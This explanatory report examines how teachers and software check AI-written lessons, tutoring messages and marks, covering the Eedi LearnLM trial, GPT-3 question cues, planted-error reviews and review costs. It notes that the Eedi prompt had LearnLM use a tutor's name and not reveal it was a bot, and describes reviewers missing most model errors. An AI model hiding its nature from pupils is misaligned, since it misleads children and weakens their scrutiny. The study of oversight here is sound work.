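Abdelghani and colleagues wanted to train French primary pupils to ask "divergent" questions, whose answers are not in the text the pupils have just read. In their earlier work, cues written by hand had helped children do this. Writing the cues took a long time, so in 2022 the researchers had GPT-3 write them.

The children read six-sentence science texts. Each cue paired a question opener with a hint. For a text about Louis Pasteur, one cue paired "What difference" with the statement that a vaccine avoids a disease while medicine treats it. The child was meant to work back from the cue to a question about how vaccines and medicine differ.

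To prepare the cues, the researchers gave GPT-3 a text and asked for five key ideas, two related words for each idea, five divergent questions, and a short answer to each question. They ran this several times per text and picked some outputs at random, because choosing the best would have overstated GPT-3's performance. They checked that these contained no inappropriate or offensive words, translated them into French with DeepL, and stored them in a database. In the lesson, a scripted character on a tablet drew its cues from the database. The children never exchanged messages with GPT-3, so it received none of their personal data.

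Two of the researchers rated the cues, one experienced with the rating scales and one new to them. They judged all of GPT-3's cues inoffensive and relevant. They also scored how closely each cue related to its text and, for cues that gave an answer, how far it went beyond the text. GPT-3's cues scored about the same as the hand-written ones on both scales.

The 75 children, aged 9 and 10, worked in three groups.

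| Group | Who wrote the cues | Hint | Questions that used the cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 children | People | The answer to one question | 77% |
| 26 children | GPT-3 | The answer to one question | 76% |
| 25 children | GPT-3 | Two keywords, such as "canning" and "freezing" | 92% |

The children who got keywords asked the largest share of divergent questions. The two groups that got answers did about equally well, which the researchers took as support for using GPT-3. But they calculated that the test had only a 14% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one they saw, so GPT-3's cues could have been somewhat better or worse than the human ones.

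The keyword group's lead over the other GPT-3 group is also less certain than reported. The researchers give a p-value of 0.04, but their test statistic (t = 1.88) corresponds to about 0.07 on the two-sided test that fits their other comparisons. All three groups asked more divergent questions in a separate test after the training than before, but there was no untrained group for comparison, so some of that gain may have come from taking the test twice.

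### What the check for offensive words left out

Abdelghani and colleagues write in their ethics section that they wanted people to verify the material before children saw it, because models can produce stereotypes and wrong content. The check they describe covered only inappropriate or offensive words. They may have read for accuracy too, but they don't mention it in their description or their rating scales.

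One of the cues they publish, from a text about bees, shows why expert review matters. The bees dance in a figure of eight to show one another where to find nectar, and GPT-3 gave "birds flying in formation and fish swimming in schools" as other examples of figure-eight choreography. Neither traces a figure of eight, since birds in formation usually fly in a V or a line and fish in a school swim in roughly the same direction.

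The cue contains no offensive words, so it would pass the check. It would probably also score well on both rating scales, because it is on topic and isn't mentioned in the text. Claims that appear nowhere in the text get the top score on the scale for going beyond the text. That suits an exercise in curiosity, but it means a reviewer cannot check a good cue by rereading the text and has to know about birds and fish or look them up. Abdelghani and colleagues do not report whether any child saw this cue.

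A reviewer could have caught another mistake in the same output using only the text. The text mentions that bees also do a semi-circular dance but doesn't explain it. GPT-3's list of key ideas gave this dance the meaning that the text gives to the figure of eight, and GPT-3 then wrote a question and an answer based on that mistake. Checking the key ideas first would have kept the mistake out of the question and answer.

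The check also came before the translation. If DeepL turned a correct English cue into a misleading French one, only someone who read the French would have noticed. Reviewers need to check the version that children will see.

The children's good results do not show whether the cues were accurate, because the researchers scored the questions and did not test what the children came to believe. A child given the cue about birds and fish could ask an excellent question, such as what else in nature moves in a figure of eight, and still come away with a false answer. The exercise would not have corrected it, because the character on the tablet gave no feedback. A current model would make fewer such mistakes than GPT-3, but a check for offensive words would still miss them.

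### A broader check with less human reading

In *Dialogic Learning in Child-Robot Interaction*, Malnatsky, Wang and colleagues describe a later project called Robot Bookworm. A small humanoid robot named Leo discussed books with 100 children aged 9 to 11, once a week for four weeks. Each child read a different book. People wrote the fixed parts of the conversation, such as greetings and reading tips, and left gaps for remarks about the child's book. A language model filled the gaps before the sessions.

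This gave the team more than 2,000 lines to check. A second model first scored each line on six criteria, including accuracy, relevance and whether a child would understand it. Human moderators then concentrated on the low-scoring lines and, according to the researchers, only glanced at the high-scoring ones. For a child who liked pirates, the model wrote a joke about grammar checkers and "Arrrr-chaic English". The scoring model rated it too complex for the age group, and a moderator had it replaced.

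Robot Bookworm's criteria were broader than those Abdelghani and colleagues describe, but many of its lines got little human attention. The team chose this method partly so that moderators would not need to know 100 books. The model that wrote the lines had only basic information about each book, so it could have invented a plot event that no moderator would recognise as false. The child, who was reading the book, was more likely to notice, but might have assumed the event came in a later chapter.

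Such a mistake probably does less harm in a chat about a story than in a science lesson. Malnatsky and colleagues report that children found the conversations interesting and felt that Leo knew them, but they do not report how many errors the moderators caught or missed.

### Live supervision in the Eedi trial

The Eedi trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 at five British secondary schools, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to pre-written hints and 74 to tutoring by text chat. When a pupil in the tutoring group got the first question of a unit wrong, the software randomly chose a human tutor working alone or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, both tutored alone and supervised LearnLM.

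Pupils saw the same screen whether the tutor was supervising LearnLM or working alone. The prompt gave LearnLM a tutor's name and an instruction not to reveal that it was a bot, although the researchers had told pupils beforehand that tutors might use AI. Pupils who believe a teacher wrote a message have less reason to doubt it, so the tutor's check matters more.

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. Tutors sent 2,691 of them (74.4%) unchanged and edited or replaced the other 926. The researchers sorted the changes by their main purpose.

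| Purpose of the change | Share of changed drafts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 44.3% | The draft asks a pupil with the right answer to explain it, and the tutor gives the explanation instead |
| Factual or contextual clarity | 33.6% | The draft asks what subtracting 0 from 20 means, and the tutor asks how many students are in the class |
| Tone or persona | 19.5% | The tutor changes "Okay" to "Great" |

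Half of the changes altered 59 characters or fewer, and about 8% altered only one or two, nearly always to remove or replace an emoji.

The tutors' changes to pacing mattered more. The researchers had told LearnLM to guide pupils with questions, and it often kept asking them after the pupil had understood. All five interviewed tutors raised this problem. One said that pupils "just got frustrated" and lost interest, so she overrode the draft. LearnLM also had no record of earlier sessions, so it could not greet a pupil as someone it had already helped. Much of what the tutors added was therefore knowledge of the child rather than of maths.

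### Which drafts the error audit covered

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes, in its main text, an audit of all 3,617 drafts that found no harmful content and five factual errors (0.1%). According to Appendix E, however, tutors flagged factual errors while classifying the reasons for changes, which they did only for the 926 drafts they had changed. The paper describes no search for errors in the 2,691 drafts that tutors sent unchanged.

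The 0.1% figure (0.14% before rounding) is therefore a lower bound, and so is Christodoulou's estimate of 12 errors per pupil a year, which is based on it. Dividing the five errors by the 926 drafts searched gives 0.54%, but that isn't the true rate either, because tutors were more likely to change a draft that contained an error.

If 1% of the unchanged drafts were wrong, there would be about 27 more errors, and the overall rate would be 0.9%. Nothing in the trial suggests a figure that high, and the tutors were experienced teachers checking short messages. To find out, someone could have reread all the unchanged drafts in about 22 hours, at 30 seconds a message.

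The five errors were mostly slips about the conversation:

- LearnLM told a pupil who had chosen "Impossible" that they had chosen "Certain".
- It asked for three numbers when there were two.
- It gave an answer option as 0.3 when the option was 0.5.
- It put the Chinese word for "triangle" into an English sentence.
- It asked whether a pupil was saying that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 was 2, and the tutor changed the 2 to 3.

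The researchers classed only the last of these as a mathematical error. None of the five taught a false method, though a pupil might well have found them confusing.

The total also depends on what counts as an error. In one exchange about a triangular prism, LearnLM drafted "Nearly there!" as feedback to a pupil, and the tutor changed it to "Not quite!" The researchers list this as a minor edit, but if the pupil was nowhere near the answer, the draft gave false feedback. Tutors made about 311 changes for "factual or contextual clarity". Most of these probably just made a question easier to follow, but a stricter reader might have counted a few as corrections of errors.

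The error rate also depends on whether it is measured per draft or per session. A typical supervised session had about eight drafts, so five errors amount to roughly one in every ninety sessions. In Eedi's *AI in Education #7*, Craig Barton refers to over 3,000 conversations, but that is the number of messages.

LearnLM also had help that a homework chatbot would lack. For each session, the software gave it the question, the pupil's wrong answer, an explanation of the misconception behind that answer, and an explanation of the correct answer. In the researchers' sample prompt, the question asks for the value of 2r² − 4r when r = −2, and the prompt includes the working that leads to 16. Eedi's library has more than 60,000 multiple-choice questions, with each wrong option linked to a common misconception. LearnLM therefore did not have to solve the problem or diagnose the mistake, and models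 are weakest at diagnosis. Its low error rate is weak evidence of how a chatbot that has to do both would perform. The researchers caution that this approach may not work as well in subjects that depend more on interpretation, such as history and literature.

### What the pupils learned

The researchers compared how pupils did after each kind of help. The brackets show 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% chance of containing the true figure if the statistical model is right.

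| Outcome | Pre-written hint | Human tutor alone | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on the next try | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) |

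The last row is the best test of learning because pupils answered a new question on a new topic without help. Supervised LearnLM beat human tutors alone by 5.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +12.4, so the true effect could be anything from a slight disadvantage to a large benefit. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that it was better. The measure covered only pupils who reached the next unit on the same day, so it cannot show how long the learning lasted.

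The lead over pre-written hints was larger, at 10.1 points (4.6 to 15.4), but that comparison is less reliable. When a pupil cancelled a tutoring session before the first message arrived, the software showed a hint, and the researchers counted the result under hints. If impatient pupils cancelled more often, the hints would have looked worse than they were.

Bibi Groot, who co-led the study, suspects that LearnLM did well because it made pupils reflect on their thinking, while the human tutors quickly found the misconception and fixed it. Three of the five tutors interviewed said they had learned from LearnLM's drafts. If they used its approach when tutoring alone, the trial may have understated LearnLM's advantage.

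These results don't show how much the supervision contributed, because no pupils received LearnLM's drafts unreviewed. The five corrections can hardly have affected the averages, but the hundreds of changes to pacing might have if they kept pupils from giving up.

Eedi has described the strength of this evidence inconsistently. Its press release used the phrase "first definitive proof", but Barton writes that the trial "is not definitive proof that AI tutoring works". Barton's description fits the interval better.

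The December 2026 study, however, found AI tutors less effective than human teachers, even though the AI teaching was fast and largely accurate, according to Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*. A reviewer who checks only for errors may therefore miss much of what makes an AI tutor less effective.

### The follow-up trials

Eedi and Google DeepMind began a larger trial in spring 2026. Its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), describes a plan to divide about 1,200 pupils in Years 8 to 10 among four groups. One group gets standard materials, one gets human tutors, and two get an AI tutor. In one of the AI groups, the tutor also has information on each pupil's past results and misconceptions. Pupils stay in the same group throughout and take STAR Maths, a standardised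 test, at the start and end. This should show whether the benefits build up over a term. The first trial could not show this because pupils switched between kinds of tutoring from session to session.

By the launch, the trial had grown to 1,525 pupils in ten schools. Both groups use a supervised AI tutor. According to Eedi's *Launched*, a human tutor "reviews, edits, or rejects every message before it reaches the student". Eedi expected results by September 2026 but does not appear to have published them yet. Even good results would not show whether the supervision was necessary, because this trial has no unsupervised group either.

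Another trial may involve less checking. *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026) registers a study of about 15,000 pupils in Years 7 to 9 at 28 British schools, running from September 2026 to June 2027. Eedi's AI tutor starts a conversation after a wrong answer, and a human tutor joins if the pupil asks for help. The registration doesn't mention anyone approving the AI's messages. If nobody does, pupils will use the AI tutor directly, which fits Eedi's plan to have moderators step in only when a conversation goes off track.

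Goel's trial compares year groups that use the platform with year groups that don't, so it tests the whole package, including emails that advise teachers. To measure what supervision adds, researchers would have to give the same AI tutor to two groups of pupils, supervise it in only one, and have experts check both sets of messages for errors afterwards.

### Review after students have read the answer

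*AI Meets Mathematics Education* (Barghorn, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2026) describes a university calculus course in Lausanne, Switzerland. In autumn 2025, a small language model trained on past questions and answers from the course began replying to students on its online forum. Each reply appeared almost at once, labelled as coming from the model, and the lecturer then reviewed it within 24 hours. By late November, students had asked 569 questions.

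| Lecturer's decision | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Approved unchanged | 26.3% |
| Edited | 1.4% |
| Kept, with a comment added | 27.6% |
| Deleted | 44.7% |

The lecturer said that replies were deleted more often for being too complicated, or for answering a different question from the one the student had meant to ask, than for factual errors. In a test before the launch, five lecturers judged 75% of the model's answers fully correct and 12% mostly correct, which leaves about 13% incorrect.

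The lecturer approved only about a quarter of the replies unchanged, while Eedi's tutors approved about three-quarters. The Lausanne model was small, had no ready-made diagnosis and answered harder, more open questions. But the reviewers' options also differed. An Eedi tutor who rejected a draft had to write another while the pupil waited, whereas the lecturer could delete a poor reply and answer later. The lecturer rarely edited replies because editing often took more effort than adding a comment or starting again. Approval rates therefore depend on how much work it takes to reject a draft, as well as on the quality of the drafts.

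The delay before review is a bigger concern. If the deletion rate applied to all 569 questions, students could read about 250 replies for up to a day before the lecturer removed them. The five lecturers also found that the model's errors were usually subtle, which makes them hard for students to spot. Of 105 students surveyed, 39% trusted the model enough to use its answers without always checking them. The students were adults and could see when the lecturer had not yet approved a reply. A ten-year-old might copy the method into an exercise book and never go back to see that the reply had been removed.

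### Who should review, and against what

The reviewer should know both the subject and the age group. Eedi's qualified teachers met this standard. Primary school teachers cover every subject, so one who is unsure about bees or the causes of a war needs time to look things up or a colleague to ask. A reviewer of stored material should be free to reject it, and should preferably not be the person who generated it. Abdelghani and colleagues acknowledge that rating their own project's material may have biased their scores.

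Reviewers also need written criteria, because someone who is asked only whether a message is "suitable" may check for nothing but bad language. With the questions below, reviewers would have caught the problems in the projects above and the invalid method for simplifying 16/64.

| Question for the reviewer | How to check | A message that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Is every factual claim true? | Look it up in a source other than the model | Fish in a school trace a figure of eight |
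| Is every step valid? | Try the method on other numbers | Cross out the 6s in 16/64 |
| Does it describe the pupil's work correctly? | Compare it with what the pupil wrote | "You said Certain", when the pupil said Impossible |
| Will a child of this age understand it? | Read the final version, in the child's language | A pirate joke about grammar checkers |
| Does it give the pupil what they need now? | Reread the pupil's last message | Another question after the pupil has understood |

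Someone reviewing a stored quiz can work through the first four questions for each item. The last question needs a real pupil, so it applies mainly to live supervision. A live tutor has only seconds and usually cannot look anything up, but can replace a doubtful claim with a question or leave it out, since the pupil loses little by missing an interesting fact about birds. After approving fifty good drafts in a row, a live tutor may also start to read less closely. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

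### Second opinions and records

Having a second person review the same material shows whether reviewers interpret the criteria the same way. In Lausanne, the five lecturers rated the same 50 answers. They agreed 92% of the time on correctness but only 62% on relevance, because some saw extra detail as helpful and others as clutter. When most answers are good, reviewers often agree by chance, so raw agreement can overstate how consistently they apply a criterion. Two people who assigned the Lausanne correctness ratings at random, in the same proportions, would still agree about 59% of the time. When agreement is low, the school should rewrite the criterion with examples before anyone reviews more material.

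Two people who review the same material separately can also estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose one finds 20 errors in a set of quizzes, the other finds 15, and 12 of these are the same. The first reviewer caught 12 of the second's 15, or 80%. If the first reviewer's 20 errors are also 80% of the total, there are 25 errors. Together they found 23, so about two remain. The number remaining is probably higher, because both reviewers are likely to miss the same subtle mistakes.

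Few schools could afford to have two people check every message, but a second person can check a random sample of the messages the first approved. The Eedi audit did not include this step. If 1% of approved messages were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time, so finding none is good evidence that the error rate is below 1%.

A later audit is only possible if someone has kept the drafts. Eedi's platform logged every draft, the tutor's decision and the message the pupil received, so the gap in its audit could still be filled. A school's record should also name the reviewer, the date, the source used to check each factual claim, the model and the prompt. If the company updates the model, earlier approvals still hold for stored quizzes but are weak evidence of the quality of new drafts. The record should also list the classes that used each item, so that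 when a pupil or parent reports a mistake, the school can correct the stored copy and tell the other children who saw it.

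## What reviewers miss, and what review costs

Eedi's tutors corrected five errors, but nobody knows how many others they approved. Measuring r, the share of errors that reviewers catch, requires knowing where the errors are, either by planting them or by having other experts search the same material separately. Nobody appears to have done this with teachers checking AI-written lessons, quizzes or tutoring messages. In the closest experiments, teachers and other experts reviewed marks and ratings.

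### Planted errors in ratings and marks

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to check Gemini 3 Flash's ratings of 12 teaching videos. The model had rated each video from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, and the researchers had secretly changed some ratings by at least two points. The reviewers caught 44% of the 26 planted errors that the researchers analysed. They also objected to 10% of the ratings that were about right.

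Larger errors were easier to catch. Reviewers spotted 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They missed nearly half of the four-point errors even though these turn the best possible rating into the worst, or the reverse.

The conditions favoured the reviewers. They had already watched and rated every video, they had been warned in the instructions that the assistant could be wrong, and more than a fifth of the ratings contained a planted error. However, the quality of a lesson is partly a matter of opinion, and the reviewers' own first ratings agreed only moderately. They might be better at catching plain factual errors in a quiz.

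*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a larger experiment on whether teachers correct a wrong mark. It showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the five answers were right. Some teachers saw four right answers, so the fair mark was 8, and the others saw one, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers told some teachers that the suggestion came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system.

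| Suggested mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average distance from fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance from fair mark, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

A teacher who accepted the 5 would have been 3 points off. On average, then, the teachers removed about half of the error when the mark was too harsh and less than half when it was too lenient, although they could have found the fair mark by counting the right answers.

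The paper puts more weight on the label. After adjusting for differences such as teachers' age and experience, it reports that the remaining error was 22% larger when a harsh mark came from AI. The unadjusted difference is about 14%. For lenient marks, the label made no reliable difference. The researchers think teachers let the harsh AI marks stand partly because they saw the AI as competent, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the human marker's ability higher in both cases.

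Every teacher saw a suggested mark, so the experiment cannot show how much the 5 influenced them. Some may have given credit for effort, and no real pupil's mark was at stake. An experiment registered as *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* would measure the influence of a suggested mark by including teachers who don't get one, but the registry lists it as still in development. One of the Greek study's authors says in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

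Planting errors in a text and counting how many reviewers catch is a better test of review than counting their edits, because a reviewer who misses an error leaves the text unchanged, just as if it were correct. *Shiksha Copilot* (2025) reports that people who reviewed AI-written lesson plans for Indian schools made few changes to them, and treats this as a sign that the plans were reliable. But the number of edits to the English plans seemed to depend on who was reviewing.

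### Automation bias in other fields

Most research on automation bias comes from outside education. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it in aviation and monitoring work: people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, and they act on its incorrect advice. In education, a tutor whose software highlights doubtful messages might skim the rest and miss problems there, and a teacher who sees a suggested mark before reading the essay might accept it even when it is wrong. The report adds that the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the screen design and whether people have to answer for the result.

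Experts can also trust AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

Accepting a model's suggestions is often sensible. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI* (2026), medical teachers sorted exam questions by the kind of thinking they required. They tended to accept the suggestions of a model that was right 95% of the time, and their accuracy rose. But a teacher who accepted every suggestion would be 95% accurate without catching a single error, so a school can't judge its reviewers by how often the material they approve is correct.

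Warnings may help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, an experiment outside education, 93% of people warned that the AI could be wrong said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those not warned. But noticing some errors is much easier than catching most of them, and the reviewers in Dong and colleagues' study missed more than half of the errors despite a warning.

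### One error in 723 messages

Five errors in 3,617 drafts is about one in 723. At ten seconds a message, a tutor would read for about two hours, on average, to reach one error. If errors occur at random, the tutor has an even chance of approving 500 messages before the first error appears, and a one-in-four chance of approving 1,000.

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner. These percentages don't apply to tutoring, because checking a sentence is different from searching a picture, but a tutor who has approved hundreds of good messages has the same reason to hurry.

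Seventeen tutors took part in the Eedi trial and flagged five errors between them, so at least 12 never flagged one. They also changed about a quarter of the drafts, which gave them another reason to keep reading. A model that made fewer errors and wrote better messages would give tutors less reason to read carefully, so they could miss a larger share of the errors that remained.

Pupils would probably still gain from the better model. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors when one message in 100 is wrong, but only 50% when one in 723 is. The number of errors that reach pupils still drops from 200 to about 70 per 100,000 messages.

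A company could measure r, and keep its tutors alert, by adding known errors to their queue. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto the X-rays of real bags. The software would have to block any planted message that a tutor approved. If tutors caught 22 of 50 planted errors, the company would know the detection rate to within about 14 percentage points. It should plant invalid methods as well as wrong answers, since a tutor who catches "7 × 8 = 54" may still approve crossing out the sixes.

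### Minecraft and circles

Reviewers also need to know enough to recognise an error. In *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?*, Walkington, Feng and colleagues (2026) observed seven American maths teachers using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to rewrite textbook problems around their seventh-graders' interests. *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?*, Aniefuna's article about the study, reports that the AI suggested Minecraft for a lesson on circles, radius and diameter. Minecraft's world is made of blocks and has no true circles, although players can build rough ones.

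Aniefuna calls this a hallucination, but it is closer to a reasoning error, because the mistake was in matching the game to the topic. The anecdote is a single case and does not appear in the paper's main text, but it shows that expertise in maths may not be enough. A teacher who understood circles perfectly could still approve the idea because they had never seen the game, while most of the class would see the problem at once.

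The teachers often lacked this kind of knowledge, and some asked ChatGPT for it. One asked whether esports had an app, and another asked the price of a YouTube subscription. This is a reasonable way to get ideas but a weak way to check the details of a problem, since the same model wrote the problem.

When the teachers knew the subject, they caught many errors. One pointed out that nobody can have half a coin. Another noticed that a problem about a plane, rewritten to be about a car, had the driver breaking the speed limit. Even so, Walkington and colleagues warn that including a teacher in the process does not guarantee that the teacher will check the output, or that the checking will be effective.

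Students sometimes notice faults that teachers do not report. In *Mathematics Teachers Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation* (2026), teachers identified no mathematical errors in the final versions of AI-written problems, but students described the mathematics as unclear in 18 comments. One student couldn't work out whether something was positive or negative. The teachers had caught other faults earlier, including a problem about circles that the software had rewritten without any circles.

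Adding reviewers does not help if they all lack the same knowledge. One biology video in Dong and colleagues' experiment said that a cell copies its DNA in the first phase of meiosis, the division that produces eggs and sperm, but the copying happens before meiosis begins. All 12 reviewers initially accepted this explanation as essentially correct, even though the model they were checking had flagged the mistake. One commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge.

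Checking a model's output against a textbook can help teachers catch some of these problems. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) quotes a teacher who compared a model's twelve-question test with the class textbook and found that only three or four questions matched it. Another teacher warned that AI can present wrong content in a polished structure, and that a teacher without a grounding in the subject would pass that content on to pupils.

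### How much staff time review takes

The amount of checking depends mainly on how much pupils use the tutor. Suppose a school has 1,000 pupils, and each has one tutoring chat a week for 35 weeks. If the model sends eight messages per chat, about as many as in a typical supervised Eedi session, the school has 280,000 messages a year to check. If one message in 723 contains an error, about 387 of them would be wrong.

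The table compares three ways to review the messages. It assumes that a reviewer reads a message in ten seconds, costs £25 an hour and catches 44% of the errors in the messages they read, the rate in the video experiment. For high-risk review, it also assumes that the school can pick out a tenth of all messages and that this tenth contains 60% of the errors.

| Approach | Messages read | Hours a year | Cost | Errors caught |
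|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every message | 280,000 | 778 | £19,400 | 170 |
| Random 5% sample | 14,000 | 39 | £970 | 9 |
| High-risk tenth | 28,000 | 78 | £1,900 | 102 |

Heavier use quickly makes full review impractical. At Christodoulou's estimate of 8,750 messages per pupil a year, checking every message would take more than 24,000 hours, or the full working time of about 20 people at 1,200 hours each.

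Live supervision also takes more staff time than the reading itself, because tutors have to be on duty when pupils need them. If a class of thirty all used the chatbot at once and each pupil needed a reply every minute, each minute's drafts would take 300 seconds to read. Keeping up would take five tutors, even if they edited nothing.

Reviewing a random sample catches few errors, but it lets a school estimate how common errors are. The 5% sample would contain about 19 errors, and reviewers would find 9 of them. A school that counted only those 9 would put the error rate at less than half its true level, so it needs an estimate of r here too.

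High-risk review looks like the best value in the table only because we assume that the selected tenth contains 60% of the errors. If the selection were no better than chance, reviewers would catch 17 errors instead of 102. *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) describes a course in which AI marked scanned tests and flagged the cases it was unsure about for a person to check. This saves a lot of routine work but misses errors the model makes confidently.

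Past errors may be a better guide to which feedback needs review. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, 137 of the 167 faulty feedback messages went to students who had answered incorrectly. Two of the 38 exam tasks produced more than 30 faulty messages each, while 13 produced none. A school could therefore check a small sample of feedback from every task, then read all the feedback from tasks where errors turn up.

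Reviewing material in advance takes less time per pupil because one check serves everyone who uses it. The teachers in the Minecraft study took about four minutes to produce each problem with ChatGPT, including corrections. At that speed, a new version of a ten-problem assignment takes 40 minutes, and the researchers gave up their plan to make four versions of each problem. But with thirty pupils, four minutes per problem is eight seconds per pupil, less than it takes to check one chat message, and next year's class can use the same problem.

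### What the rules require

England's detailed standards for AI products in schools contain little about accuracy. Under the Department for Education's *Generative AI* product safety standards, updated in January 2026, products that pupils use should filter harmful content, record prompts and replies, and alert staff to possible safeguarding problems. Suppliers should also test products properly and make sure that they "consistently perform as intended". Products should not flatter users or show unjustified confidence. None of this requires a person or a program to check that a reply is true before a pupil reads it, although the records would let a school look for errors later.

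The government's policy paper, *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education*, goes further, stating that any AI-generated content "requires professional judgement to check for appropriateness and accuracy". A teacher can follow this advice when preparing a worksheet, but it is hard to see how a school could follow it for a chatbot that replies to pupils directly.

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026, *ASTRA*). In education, the high-risk level covers systems that decide admissions, assess what pupils have learned, judge what level of education suits them, or watch for cheating in tests. A program that marks essays would normally count as high-risk. A chatbot that only answers questions may not, but one that assesses pupils' answers to steer their learning probably would.

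Suppliers of high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output. The Act does not require those people to approve each message or mark before a pupil sees it. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest, so schools and suppliers should check the current date.

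State guidance in the US is mostly advice to school districts. Washington State's, first published in 2024, recommends a "Human–AI–Human" approach, in which a person starts the work and a person reviews what the AI produces. That amounts to an accuracy check when a teacher prepares a lesson, but it doesn't require anyone to approve a chatbot's replies. Ohio required districts to adopt an AI policy by July 2026, but didn't itself require a check on each output. New York City is stricter about responsibility, making teachers answer for the accuracy of AI-assisted material, but it too lets them choose how to check it.

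### Why imperfect review can still help

A reviewer who misses more than half of the errors may still protect pupils better than they can protect themselves. If pupils alone would notice 25% of 1,000 errors, 750 would go unnoticed. A reviewer who catches 44% would let 560 through, so fewer would go unnoticed even if pupils noticed none of those, perhaps because they trusted the reviewer. The same holds whenever pupils alone would notice less than 44%, as was probably true of the adults in the statistics experiment.

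Review can also do some harm. Dong and colleagues' reviewers objected to one in ten sound ratings. If a tutor objected to good draft messages at the same rate, they would rewrite about 100 of them for every one or two drafts that were wrong, and might add mistakes of their own. Many of the rewrites would be as good as the originals or better, as the Eedi tutors' changes to pacing probably were, but pupils would wait longer for them.

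The harder objection is that staff could use the time for something else. Reviewing every message in the example would take 778 hours and prevent about 170 errors a year among 1,000 pupils, or one for every six pupils. The same hours would be enough for more than 1,500 half-hour tutoring sessions. A school might reasonably prefer the extra tutoring if the errors were mostly slips like the ones in the Eedi trial, but it might not if many of them taught false methods.

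## Automatic checks as a substitute for reviewers

In the example above, staff would spend 778 hours a year reading every message for a school of 1,000 pupils. Software can check each message in seconds, at any hour, without the lapses in attention that a reviewer can have after five hundred good messages. Whether it can replace the reviewer depends on how many errors it catches and how many good messages it blocks.

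### Asking the model several times

The simplest check, self-consistency, needs only one model. Software gives the model the same question several times, groups the replies by final answer and keeps the most common answer. This can help because the model's word choice is partly random, so a mistake in one attempt may not recur in the next.

Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, asked the version of ChatGPT available in December 2022 to solve about 75 textbook problems so that its worked solutions could serve as hints. Six university students then checked the solutions.

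| Subject | Problems | Wrong with one attempt | Wrong with the commonest of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 24 | 25% | 0% |
| Intermediate algebra | 15 | 47% | 2% |
| College algebra | 11 | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | 24 | 29% | 13% |

The 2% figures are averages over the six checkers. One problem in 15 would be 7%, so the checkers must occasionally have disagreed or broken a tie differently. About three of the 24 statistics problems stayed wrong because ChatGPT's most common answer was wrong.

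The study also measured learning in 274 adults recruited online. They answered three questions, practised on five more, then answered the first three again. Scores rose by 17.0 percentage points with ChatGPT's hints, 11.6 with human tutors' hints and 1.9 with only the answer. The difference between the two kinds of hint could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42), and the ChatGPT group started about 10 points lower, which left it more room to improve. One of the researchers had read every ChatGPT hint beforehand and dropped any question whose hint was faulty, so these gains are not evidence that voting protects learners.

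Voting compares only final answers. That was enough here, because every faulty hint had both bad working and a wrong answer. Voting would not remove the crossed-out sixes, since 1/4 would win the vote and the software might keep an attempt that reached it by the invalid method. Current models seldom get a school answer wrong, so a larger share of their remaining errors are probably correct answers reached by invalid working.

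### When a vote confirms the error

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt. A pupil who asks once has a 30% chance of getting a wrong answer. If the model answers ten times and the pupil is given the most common answer, that answer will be right about 90% of the time even if all the wrong attempts agree with one another, and more often if they don't.

But voting makes errors more likely on the physics question for which GPT-5.1 chose the same wrong option in 87% of its attempts. That option would win more than 99% of ten-attempt votes, so a pupil's chance of seeing the right answer would fall from at most 13% with a single attempt to less than 1% with voting. The error would also look better supported, because most attempts would give the same answer.

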